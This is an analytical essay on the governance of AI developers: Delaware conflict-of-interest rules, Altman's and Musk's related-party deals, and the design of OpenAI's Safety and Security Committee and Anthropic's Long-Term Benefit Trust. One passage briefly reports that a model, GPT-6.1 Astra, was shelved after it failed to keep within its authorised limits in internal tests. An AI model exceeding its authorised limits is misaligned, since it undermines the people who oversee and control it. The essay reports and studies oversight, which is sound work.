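A disinterested director is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it and has no material relationship with anyone who does. An interest or relationship is material if one would reasonably expect it to impair the director's objectivity. Directors of listed companies who pass the stock exchange's independence test get the strong presumption described earlier. When the deal involves a controlling shareholder, the board applies the exchange's test as if that shareholder were the company. If someone with a stake in the deal nominated a director, that is not, by itself, evidence of a conflict. The law firm Haynes Boone notes that it is still unclear how judges will apply the presumption and the definitions of materiality.

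Stricter rules apply to controlling shareholders, so the definition of control matters a great deal. A person has control in any of three ways:

- by holding a majority of the votes for directors;
- by having the right to choose a majority of the board;
- by holding at least a third of the votes, together with managerial authority, if this gives the person power equivalent to a majority holder's.

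The third test requires at least a third of the votes. Elon Musk had about 22% of the votes at Tesla in the case over his 2018 pay package. The judge, Kathaleen McCormick, still found that he had exercised "transaction-specific control" (Teslarati, *Elon Musk demands Delaware Judge recuse herself after ‘support’ post*). Under the new definition, 22% would be enough only if he also had the right to choose most of the board. The OpenAI Foundation appears to qualify as a controlling shareholder of OpenAI's operating company because it elects the directors.

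A deal that gives a controlling shareholder a benefit other shareholders do not share has its own safe harbours. One is approval by a committee of at least two directors whom the board has found disinterested and has given the power to negotiate and reject the deal. The other is to make the deal conditional from the start on a vote of the disinterested shareholders. Either is enough, and so is proof that the deal is fair. If the controlling shareholder is buying out everyone else, the deal needs both the committee's approval and the shareholder vote, unless it is fair.

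The shareholder vote is easier to win than it sounds because only votes cast count. If the holders of 40% of the disinterested shares vote, the holders of slightly more than 20% of all disinterested shares can approve the deal for everyone.

### Counting votes on a seven-member board

Suppose a developer has seven directors, as Anthropic does, and three of them own shares in a data-centre company that wants a contract. If the full board decides, three of the four disinterested directors must vote in favour, because the statute requires a majority of all disinterested directors then serving, not just of those who attend. A disinterested director's absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against.

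Full recusal could leave the board without a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. Delaware's usual quorum is a majority of the board, which in this case is four. If the three conflicted directors leave, the remaining four can meet. But if one of the four is ill, a conflicted director has to be present to make up the quorum, which section 144 allows. To approve anything, all three disinterested directors must then vote in favour. The board can avoid this by setting up a committee of disinterested directors beforehand.

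Four conflicted directors are a majority of the board, so this safe harbour requires a committee. The committee must have at least two members, each of whom the board has found to be disinterested. Approval takes two votes, whether two or all three of the remaining directors serve. The number of votes needed has therefore fallen from three to two, even though more directors have a conflict.

The conflicted majority can also influence who serves on the committee. If one of the three disinterested directors is known to oppose the contract, the board can appoint only the other two. A developer could prevent this with a bylaw that puts every disinterested director on the committee. If six directors were conflicted, the board could not form a valid committee, and the company would need a shareholder vote or proof that the contract was fair.

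### The fight over the 2025 amendment

The amendment, Senate Bill 21, followed complaints that Delaware's courts had become unpredictable for companies with powerful shareholders. In a 2024 case about the dating company Match Group, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a controlling shareholder needed both an independent committee and a shareholder vote to avoid a full review of a deal's fairness. Musk had also moved Tesla and SpaceX out of the state after McCormick struck down his pay package. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025.

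Supporters of the amendment argue that companies need to know in advance which procedure will protect a deal. Klehr Harrison (2026), a law firm, describes the amendment as restoring predictability after the Match decision. *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026) adds that the legislature also wanted to limit excessive litigation. Another motive was to protect the large sums Delaware earns from companies incorporated there, a need that officials stressed, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the amendment for the state. All three sources come from law firms with an interest in Delaware's corporate business, though this does not make the argument for predictability wrong.

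Critics object that the amendment lets a committee provide protection no matter when the board formed it (*DExit*, 2025). Delaware's courts previously expected a conflicted board to form its committee before anyone negotiated the economic terms. A committee formed after the price is settled can reject the deal, but it will find it harder to get better terms.

The amendment also limits which company records shareholders can inspect. If they have a proper purpose, they can usually get board minutes, board papers, and the questionnaires in which directors describe their ties. Emails are much harder to get. The minutes, papers and questionnaires may not contain the facts a shareholder needs to overcome the presumption in favour of a listed company's directors. For example, a friendship or promised job that a director left off the questionnaire is unlikely to appear in the minutes.

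Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder of the power company Clearway Energy, challenged the amendment after Clearway agreed to buy assets from its controlling shareholder for $117 million. According to Mondaq, he argued that the legislature had unlawfully reduced the power of Delaware's Court of Chancery to do justice in individual cases, and had wiped out shareholders' existing claims. The amendment applies to past deals as well as new ones, except where a lawsuit was pending or finished by 17 February 2025. Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law* (2026) reports that Clearway's lawyers replied that the amendment "prescribes the framework for adjudicating" claims without extinguishing them.

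The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both of Rutledge's arguments on 27 February 2026. Bell, Kristy and colleagues explain in *Open for Business* that the ruling preserved the safe harbours and their retroactive effect. It settled whether the legislature had the power to make these changes, but not whether they were good policy.

The critics have the better case where AI developers are concerned, because a shareholder's lawsuit is one of the few outside checks on these deals and the amendment makes it harder to win. The amendment's predictability is still a benefit, especially for directors who have done nothing wrong. A developer can voluntarily restore part of the check by writing a full recusal rule into its bylaws. Section 144 still lets people ask a court to stop a deal that breaks the company's charter or bylaws, so the rule would be much easier to enforce there than in an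 internal policy.

### OpenAI and Altman's other investments

In Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business, a document shown in court on 12 May 2026 listed Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, including about $1.7 billion in Helion, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The judge later dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reports, but the trial was not about whether OpenAI's deals with these companies were fair.

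Altman has owned shares in Helion since 2014 and invested $375 million in 2021. A 2024 agreement gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy electricity from Helion in future. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion's latest funding round at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times its January 2025 valuation of $5.4 billion. OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of Helion. The value of Altman's own stake would have risen on paper from about $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion.

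OpenAI refused, and staff doubted whether the technology would work. But according to Mint, OpenAI still obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, roughly the output of 25 Hoover Dams. Altman told the court he knew of a second agreement in March 2026 but not its details. He left Helion's board that month. OpenAI had not received any power from Helion by the time he testified.

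Thrive Capital, another large investor in OpenAI, was due to lead the funding round instead. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* puts the resulting valuation at $15.5 billion and Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more. The article is weak evidence because it is a sensational Chinese retelling of American press reports.

An earlier request by Altman was even harder for OpenAI's board to control. While SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to put money into Helion as well, and it did. A chief executive could give an investor better terms at his main company in return for help with his private one. There is no evidence that Altman did so. OpenAI was not a party to the Helion investment, so its board had no deal to vote on and no procedure to follow under section 144. A conflicts policy would have to cover favours from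 OpenAI's investors and suppliers as well as OpenAI's own contracts.

The largest contract is with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman was an early investor. On 14 January 2026 OpenAI agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras's computing capacity through 2028. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the deal's value at more than $10 billion. By April it was $20 billion, about 39 times Cerebras's revenue for the previous year. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed to lend Cerebras $1 billion and could receive about 10% of its shares.

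Those shares give OpenAI some protection if it has overpaid, because it would own part of the company that received the money. But another chipmaker might still have offered a better price. The public learned these terms because Cerebras was preparing to list its shares.

OpenAI also announced an investment in Merge Labs in January 2026. In the summer of 2025, Altman had proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family office holds shares. The acquisition talks were no longer active by December, though the two companies continued to discuss a launch agreement in 2026.

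It is hard to judge how well OpenAI's board handled any of this. After Altman's return in 2023, the new board created an audit committee to review conflicts and adopted a stronger policy, but by April 2026 it had not published the details. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, testified in May that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. If so, the board had the information it needed. His testimony does not show who chose the deals to consider, or whether the staff assessing them felt free to object.

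Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would be a poor choice to supervise these deals in Altman's place. The House Oversight Committee (2026) noted that Brockman holds stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a share of Altman's family fund. In its letter of 8 May, the committee asked OpenAI to provide a briefing on its audit committee and all its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 by 22 May. Four days later, the attorneys general of six states asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's conflicts before OpenAI listed its shares.

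These officials are all Republicans, and the committee's chairman, James Comer, had supported Musk's work in government. Musk competes with OpenAI and was suing it at the time. These are good reasons to be careful with their accusations of self-dealing, but the request for OpenAI's policies is reasonable whoever makes it. A listing would have forced some disclosure under the related-party rule, Item 404. OpenAI has since postponed its listing until it can make what Altman called "confident safety decisions" (Marketplace, *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*, 2026). The delay may be good for safety, but it also postpones that disclosure.

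### Deals among Musk's companies

Altman can at least recuse himself and let someone else negotiate for OpenAI, but Musk often controls both sides when his companies deal with each other.

| Date | Deal | Value | Musk's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | xAI buys X, formerly Twitter, with its own shares | X at $33 billion after debt; xAI at $80 billion | Controlled both |
| January 2026 | Tesla agrees to invest in xAI | $2 billion | Ran both and was Tesla's largest shareholder |
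| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI with its own shares | xAI at $250 billion; SpaceX at $1 trillion | Controlled both |

When one company buys another with shares, the two valuations determine how much of the combined company each group of investors receives. At the stated values, xAI's investors were entitled to 20% of the enlarged SpaceX. If xAI was really worth $150 billion, the combined company would be worth $1.15 trillion, and xAI's investors would hold $230 billion of it, a gain of $80 billion at the expense of SpaceX's existing shareholders. If Musk owned 40% of SpaceX and 60% of xAI, he would lose $32 billion on the first holding and gain $48 billion on the second, whereas someone who owned shares only in SpaceX would have no gain to offset the loss.

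Tesla's investment raised a different problem, because Musk does not hold a majority of Tesla's votes. In November 2025 its shareholders voted on a non-binding proposal to invest in xAI. The proposal received more votes for than against, but less than half when abstentions were counted, and Tesla invested anyway.

Tesla shareholders have sued in Delaware, alleging that Musk's purchase of Twitter and his work at xAI harmed Tesla. Among other remedies, they want a court to make him give up his stake in xAI. The Spokesman-Review's *Delaware judge accused of bias reassigns Musk cases* reports that Musk and Tesla's directors deny the claims and say Tesla has thrived under him. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, so a court that agreed with the shareholders would have to work out how many of his SpaceX shares to take.

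So far the dispute has mostly been about who should hear it. McCormick handed the cases to other judges in 2026 after the defendants accused her of bias because her LinkedIn account had endorsed a post celebrating a verdict against Musk. She denied being biased and said she had not read the post. A Delaware judge then ruled that the cases belonged in Texas, where Tesla had moved. The shareholders appealed in May (Price, 2026, *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*), and by September they were asking the Delaware Supreme Court to keep three lawsuits in the state (Corso, 2026, *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State*).

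A company's state of incorporation could decide whether similar shareholder lawsuits go ahead. Under a Texas law passed in 2025, Tesla has required shareholders who sue on the company's behalf to own at least 3% of its shares. That is $30 billion of stock for every $1 trillion of Tesla's value, far more than most investors could assemble.

In October 2026 Musk said that a merger of SpaceX and Tesla would be a good idea. SpaceX's board formed a special committee to evaluate one, and Tesla formed its own to explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Separate committees are the right start, provided that each has its own advisers and can reject the deal. But Musk has the votes to replace SpaceX's directors, including those on its committee. Tesla's committee is in a stronger position, and could require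 approval of any merger by a majority of the shares Musk does not own.

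## Building a safety oversight body that is independent

Recusal works when a few people have a stake in one deal. It works much less well when a frontier developer is deciding whether to release a model, because its executives and most of the staff who advise them own shares whose value depends on the decision. If they all withdrew, almost nobody who understood the model would be left to decide. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore each given some power over safety to a separate group, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) at OpenAI and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) at Anthropic.

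### The design choices

The power to remove committee members matters more than the power to appoint them. An executive who appoints a member influences the committee once, but one who can remove the member has influence at every vote. Fixed terms of several years, with removal only for misconduct or incapacity, solve most of this problem. If members choose their own successors, executives lose their influence over appointments, but the committee may come to consist of people who think alike.

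Members need to be paid because the work is demanding. The safest form of pay is a cash fee set in advance for the whole term. Paying members in shares brings back the conflict of interest that the body exists to avoid. Anthropic's outside directors, for example, will receive about three-quarters of their pay in stock. A safety committee made up of such directors has a financial stake in releases, though a far smaller one than the founders have.

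Members of the safety body who also sit on the main board hear about plans early. But they have usually approved the budget and revenue targets that a delay would upset, and may be reluctant to undo their own decisions. One compromise is to let a member of the safety body attend board meetings as an observer who receives the papers but cannot vote.

The body also needs access to raw test results and to the staff who produced them, without going through the chief executive. This access is of little use if nobody has time to read the results. If a developer makes ten significant releases a year and checking the evidence for each takes 40 hours, a member who did this properly would spend 400 hours on it, more than a fifth of a working year. Most members have other jobs, so they need their own technical staff and lawyers, and a budget that executives cannot cut because members asked difficult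 questions.

Finally, the body may have the power to advise on a release, to veto it or to approve it. Veto and approval powers work differently when time is short. Suppose a company wants to release a model on Monday and the body gets the test report on Friday evening. If the release needs the body's approval, the company has to wait. If the body has only a veto, the release goes ahead unless its members read the report, agree on an objection and vote over the weekend.

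### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the SSC on 28 May 2024. Two leaders of the company's safety work had resigned earlier that month. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

The first version of the committee failed almost every test of independence. Its nine members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees (OpenAI, 2024), so Altman and people who worked for him held six of the nine seats. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman sat on that too. Its first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards, when the company had just begun training its next frontier model.

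OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024. Altman and the employees left, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. OpenAI said the committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

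At that point the board could still have reversed all this by itself. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made it harder to reverse in October 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to oppose the conversion of its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The main terms on safety were:

- The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints and removes OpenAI Group's directors.
- The SSC remains a committee of the foundation. It can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
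- On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, leaving aside the shareholders' returns.
- The SSC's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but can attend its board meetings and see the safety information that its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the SSC's chair, had to be people who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board.

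The duty to consider only the mission is much stricter than an ordinary public benefit corporation's duty to balance several interests. But its force depends on who decides what counts as a safety question. An executive who wants to cut testing from eight weeks to four could present the change to the board as a scheduling decision, and the directors could then take lost revenue into account.

The committee's power is also a veto. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The committee can overrule that decision, but if it does nothing, the release goes ahead.

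Overlap between the two boards is probably the committee's biggest weakness. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms were stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and she said that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In late 2025, Kolter's three colleagues on the SSC sat on both boards.

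The foundation has an institutional stake too, because it owns 26% of OpenAI Group. If the company were worth $1 trillion, a delay that cut its value by 10% would cost the foundation $26 billion. No member of the SSC would lose that money personally. But the foundation pays for its charitable work out of this wealth, so a director could sincerely believe that an early release would do more good than a late one.

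OpenAI's 2026 models gave the SSC difficult decisions. In September the company began to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model that it rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving the model was cautious, but the decision alone does not show who insisted on it. Altman could have cancelled the release himself with the SSC's agreement, or the SSC could have overruled him. The decision would be evidence of the committee's independence only if the committee had asked for more caution than management wanted.

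### Paul Christiano's two posts

In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he later founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. This experience equips him well to judge a model's safety. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models.

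Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had joined the boards of both the foundation and the company, and described his government work in the past tense. But the OpenAI Foundation's own announcement describes him as a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board and a current adviser at CAISI. The board role matters because an observer owes the company none of a director's duties. His appointment gave the foundation a second director who was not also a director of OpenAI Group, about a month before the attorneys general's deadline.

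The foundation says that Christiano, as a government adviser, will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters "as well as all model evaluations". The recusal rightly covers other developers' models, because a harsh official report on a rival's model could help OpenAI. Federal law would require much of this recusal anyway, since it is a crime for an official to take part in a government matter that affects the finances of an organisation he serves as a director, unless he has a waiver or an exemption applies.

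But the recusal does not clearly cover general standards for the industry, which could affect OpenAI as much as a test of one model. Christiano may also have seen confidential results from OpenAI's competitors when he evaluated frontier models at CAISI, and the recusal cannot remove that knowledge. OpenAI could deal with this by asking him to leave any SSC discussion in which such knowledge would be useful. The recusal also prevents him from helping the government test models, even though he still works for it and testing is his expertise.

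Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's LTBT, handled a similar overlap in 2024 by resigning to become head of AI safety at the government institute that later became CAISI. Resignation was the cleaner solution. Keeping both posts is defensible if very few people have his knowledge, but a fixed end date for the government job would make it easier to defend.

He joins Kolter as the second SSC member who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board. If the three outside directors from 2024 all still serve, the committee has five members, and he and Kolter need one more vote to halt a release.

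### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust is less directly involved in the release decision than the SSC is. It has up to five trustees, whose main power is to choose directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 filing for Anthropic's listing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

The trust is more financially independent than OpenAI's foundation. It acts through a single Class T share, which pays nothing and which the trustees cannot sell. Under Anthropic's rules, the trustees should have no financial interest in the company. The trust would therefore lose nothing if Anthropic's value fell by 10%, while the foundation would lose billions from the same fall at OpenAI.

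Trustees choose their own successors, so Anthropic's executives cannot dismiss a trustee for causing trouble. But the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

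Some trustees have left because of conflicts of interest. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, a few months before Christiano left for the government. Such departures are good for independence, but the trust lost two of its five original members within a year of its creation, including the one who knew most about AI alignment.

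Later appointments have added experience in running institutions. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, works in global health. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, is a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The blogger thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This criticism is reasonable if trustees have to judge technical disputes themselves, but less so if their job is to choose directors who can.

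The directors nearest to such disputes sit on the board's safety and risk committee. In October 2026, according to The Standard, its two members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. If Narasimhan recused himself from a decision about biological research, only Liddell would be left to make it. Adding two or three members would be an easy improvement.

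Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decided whether to release a more capable model. If they decided to proceed, they had to tell the board and the trust before acting. Advance notice allows trustees to object and, over time, to replace directors who ignore them, but it does not stop the release. Frazier said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

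### Which votes can override the trust

Anthropic's listing gave its founders voting power that does not depend on how much of the company they own. The Class F share, which they hold through Founder LLC, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If all the other voting shares had 10 billion votes in total, the Class F share would have about 10.04 billion.

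Selling more shares to the public does not dilute this majority. When it priced the offering, Anthropic (2026) said it was itself selling about 956 million shares, so the Class F share would have gained about 960 million votes to match. The founders own a little under a tenth of Anthropic's shares, judging by their holdings in September and the company's value when trading opened.

| Decision | Votes needed | Who can deliver them |
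|---|---|---|
| Elect or remove three of the trust's directors | The trust's vote | The trustees |
| Appoint or remove the trust's fourth director | The trust's vote and the consent of the board's nominating committee | The trustees and the committee together |
| Elect the other three directors | A majority of the general shareholder vote | Any four of the seven founders |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Normally a majority of the board | The trust's three directors and the fourth, if they agree |
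| Abolish the trust | All seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights | The founders with other shareholders, probably including employees |

An aggregator reported a restriction on the fourth director, and thezvi, who read the filing closely, supports this by saying that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others. Anthropic says the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove these directors, which leaves room for an exception.

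This seat could decide a dispute between the founders and the trust, because each side can count on at most three directors of its own choosing. If the director in this seat resigned and the nominating committee refused every replacement, the board could split three to three. Before the listing, the chief executive could break ties. If he still can, the founders' side would win, and the trust would have lost its majority even though no one had abolished it.

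Abolition looks harder, because a single founder can prevent it. If each of the seven independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, all seven would agree only 48% of the time. But they have worked together for years and would discuss it first, so unanimity would be more likely than that.

The shareholder vote is harder to assess. If the Class F share counts towards it, seven founders who agree can carry the vote alone, and the requirement adds nothing. But Tallarita's warning to NPR about an alliance of founders and employees implies that the founders need other votes, as does thezvi's reading of the filing.

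Employees vote on certain special matters through their own Class E shares. According to thezvi, an employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The rule favours people with less of their own money at stake. It does not remove their interest in the share price, because someone who has promised shares to a malaria charity may want them to be worth as much as possible.

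Founders and employees together own at most about a quarter of Anthropic's shares. They could still have a majority of the relevant votes, because Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares and the Class E votes add to the founders' and employees' total. Stokel-Walker calls changing the structure "wickedly tricky", which is true for outsiders, but it would be much easier for a united group of founders with loyal staff.

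The founders could also lose control by disagreeing. According to Popular AI, if a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary Class A shareholders. Seven founders can tie only if someone abstains, but six could split three to three, and public investors would then decide the vote.

### Powerless, or a backstop

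Critics can point out that the trust cannot stop a release, dismiss the chief executive or be sure of a majority on the board. Anthropic was open about part of this from the beginning. In late 2023 a spokesperson said the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

Defenders reply that this restraint is deliberate. Part-time trustees would make poor day-to-day managers, and a body that could shut down a product on a whim would frighten customers, staff and investors. The trust is supposed to choose good directors in ordinary years and replace bad ones if the company goes badly wrong. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it also allowed a large majority of shareholders to change it without the trustees' consent, reasoning that the design was new and might fail, and it is sensible to have some way of correcting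 a foolish or captured trust.

OpenAI's directors had every formal power they needed to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. TIME reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen at his company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening there too. Anthropic's trustees would face the same threat from staff if their directors dismissed Dario Amodei, and they have weaker formal powers than OpenAI's directors had.

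The trust protects Anthropic from outside investors, who cannot abolish it without every founder's consent. It will also matter more once most of the founders have gone and the Class F share lapses. According to The Standard, the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. Outside shareholders could therefore replace only some of the directors they elect in any one year. But thezvi expects the founders' control to last well beyond the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. The trust is therefore weakest against the people running the company during the years that the company considers most dangerous. It can slow the founders down and make a dispute public, and it might win if the founders are divided.

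### Founder control and advisory boards

Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, an investor website. No outside body chooses any of Meta's directors, so even a weak trust is, at least formally, an improvement on Meta's arrangement. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites The New York Times as a gentler precedent for Anthropic's shares. To protect the newspaper's independence, holders of a special class of shares, most of which belong to a family trust, elect about 70% of its directors. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, however, the family also owns part of the business.

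Meta has one independent body, the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Its design is good in several respects. The board has its own staff and is funded through a separate trust, into which Meta paid $130 million. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, and it has overruled Meta many times and published its reasons. Its weakness is its narrow scope. It has no say over the release of Meta's AI models, and when Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, it could only criticise the decision afterwards.

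On 26 March 2019 Google announced a purely advisory body, an eight-member council on the ethics of AI that was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. The protest had little to do with the council's powers, but the dissolution showed how weak its position was, because Google had created it with a blog post and could end it the same way.

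An advisory board can still have some influence if its members are willing to resign in public. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted eight to four against a limited trial of Tasers mounted on drones. Axon soon announced plans for Taser drones in schools. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and the company suspended the project. But members can resign only once, and when they do, the company loses the people most willing to object.

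### Evidence that a safety body is independent

Outsiders know what the board opposed in the Axon vote, how many members opposed it and what the company did next. That kind of evidence is missing for OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

Even a simple count of decisions would help outsiders judge whether a committee is independent. Suppose an independent committee would demand changes to one release in ten, on average, and a rubber-stamp committee would never demand any. The independent committee would still have a 35% chance of approving ten releases in a row without changes, so outsiders could learn very little from ten approvals. Its chance of approving thirty in a row would be only about 4%, so a run that long should make them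 suspicious.

A committee that has never refused a release may still have influence, because executives who expect it to be strict may fix problems before they ask for approval. A count of refusals would miss this influence, so developers should record what management first proposed, what the committee asked for, and what changed before the release. They could publish a summary six months later, without details that would help attackers or competitors. OpenAI could send the full record to the two attorneys general, who have the power to enforce the committee's terms but may otherwise never hear of a breach.

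Appointments are much weaker evidence. Anthropic's founders may have welcomed the trust's choice of Narasimhan or Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, as a director. It would be stronger evidence if the trust appointed someone the founders had opposed, or kept a director who had voted to delay a profitable model. At OpenAI, the equivalent would be the foundation reappointing SSC members after they had blocked a release that Altman wanted.

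## Getting complete and accurate information to the board

A committee that can halt a release will do so only if its members learn that something is wrong, and most of what they learn comes from executives. Delaware law requires executives to tell directors what matters to the board's decisions, and requires directors to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board. Shareholders can rarely enforce either duty, so a developer needs a stricter procedure of its own.

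### What executives must tell directors

Directors cannot check everything themselves, so Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and carefully chosen experts, and presume that these reports are accurate and complete. But a board's decision loses its usual legal protection if people who stand to gain from it have deceived the board.

Executives can defraud a board by staying silent, as the Delaware Supreme Court found in *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan, Inc.* (1989). The publisher Macmillan was for sale in 1988, and its chief executive, Edward Evans, wanted the investment firm KKR to buy it instead of Robert Maxwell, a rival publisher. After the first round of bidding, Evans and Macmillan's president, William Reilly, told KKR by telephone that Maxwell had offered $89 a share in cash. Neither mentioned the call when the board met the next day. The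 board accepted KKR's bid and gave the firm an option to buy some of Macmillan's assets. The court called the silence "a fraud upon the board" and struck down the option.

The court also blamed the directors, who had let advisers chosen by Evans run the auction. Earlier that year, the investment bank Lazard had worked with management for more than 500 hours on a plan to restructure the company. A committee of outside directors then hired Lazard to assess the same plan and was not told about the earlier work. An AI developer would repeat the mistake if its safety committee hired an evaluator without being told that the evaluator had helped management design the safeguards.

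A later case tested how important a hidden fact has to be. In 2015 John Haley, chief executive of the consultancy Towers Watson, was negotiating its merger with the insurance broker Willis. Many investors thought the terms were bad for Towers. According to the opinion in *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, reproduced on Justia, a large shareholder of Willis showed Haley a pay plan for the merged company that could bring him more than $140 million over three years, compared with at most about $24 million in his last three years at Towers. He then renegotiated the deal without telling his board about the plan. The special dividend for Towers shareholders rose from $4.87 to $10 a share, but some of them sued, alleging that he had asked for no more than he needed to win their vote.

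In such a case, shareholders must show that the director had a material personal interest in the deal and did not disclose it to the board, and that a reasonable director would have thought that interest significant. Information is material if it is "relevant and of a magnitude to be important to directors" in making the decision.

The first judge dismissed the case because the directors already knew that Haley would run a bigger company and earn more, and the pay plan was only a proposal. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in 2020, holding that the proposal could have materially changed the known conflict. Sherry (2020) reports in *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged* that one justice dissented, arguing that the secret presentation added little to what the board knew. The majority took the shareholders' allegations as true and decided only that the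 case could continue. Still, if judges can disagree about whether such a proposal is material, a developer should not leave the question to the executive who received it.

Fraud on the board has become a common claim. Stuhlmiller and Mammarella (2021) counted at least eight published Delaware opinions that discussed it at length in the three years after the state's supreme court revived it in 2018. One conflicted person who deceives the board can be enough to support the claim, even if every other director is honest.

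However, the doctrine is a poor fit for misleading safety reports, because it concerns personal interests that the other shareholders do not share. An executive who hides a bad test result to protect the share price benefits along with every other shareholder, so a court would probably not count the executive's own shares as such an interest. The claim would be easier to prove if the executive's bonus depended on releasing the model by a certain date.

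Officers also have a duty to inform the board even when they have no private gain at stake. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers, as agents, must disclose facts that they should know may affect the decisions of those they work for. They must make a good-faith effort to set up information systems in their own areas and report warning signs ("red flags") to their superiors. An officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law must act on it, even if it concerns another department. For example, a developer's head of security could not ignore evidence that a colleague had sent a regulator false test results.

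### The board's duty to build a reporting system

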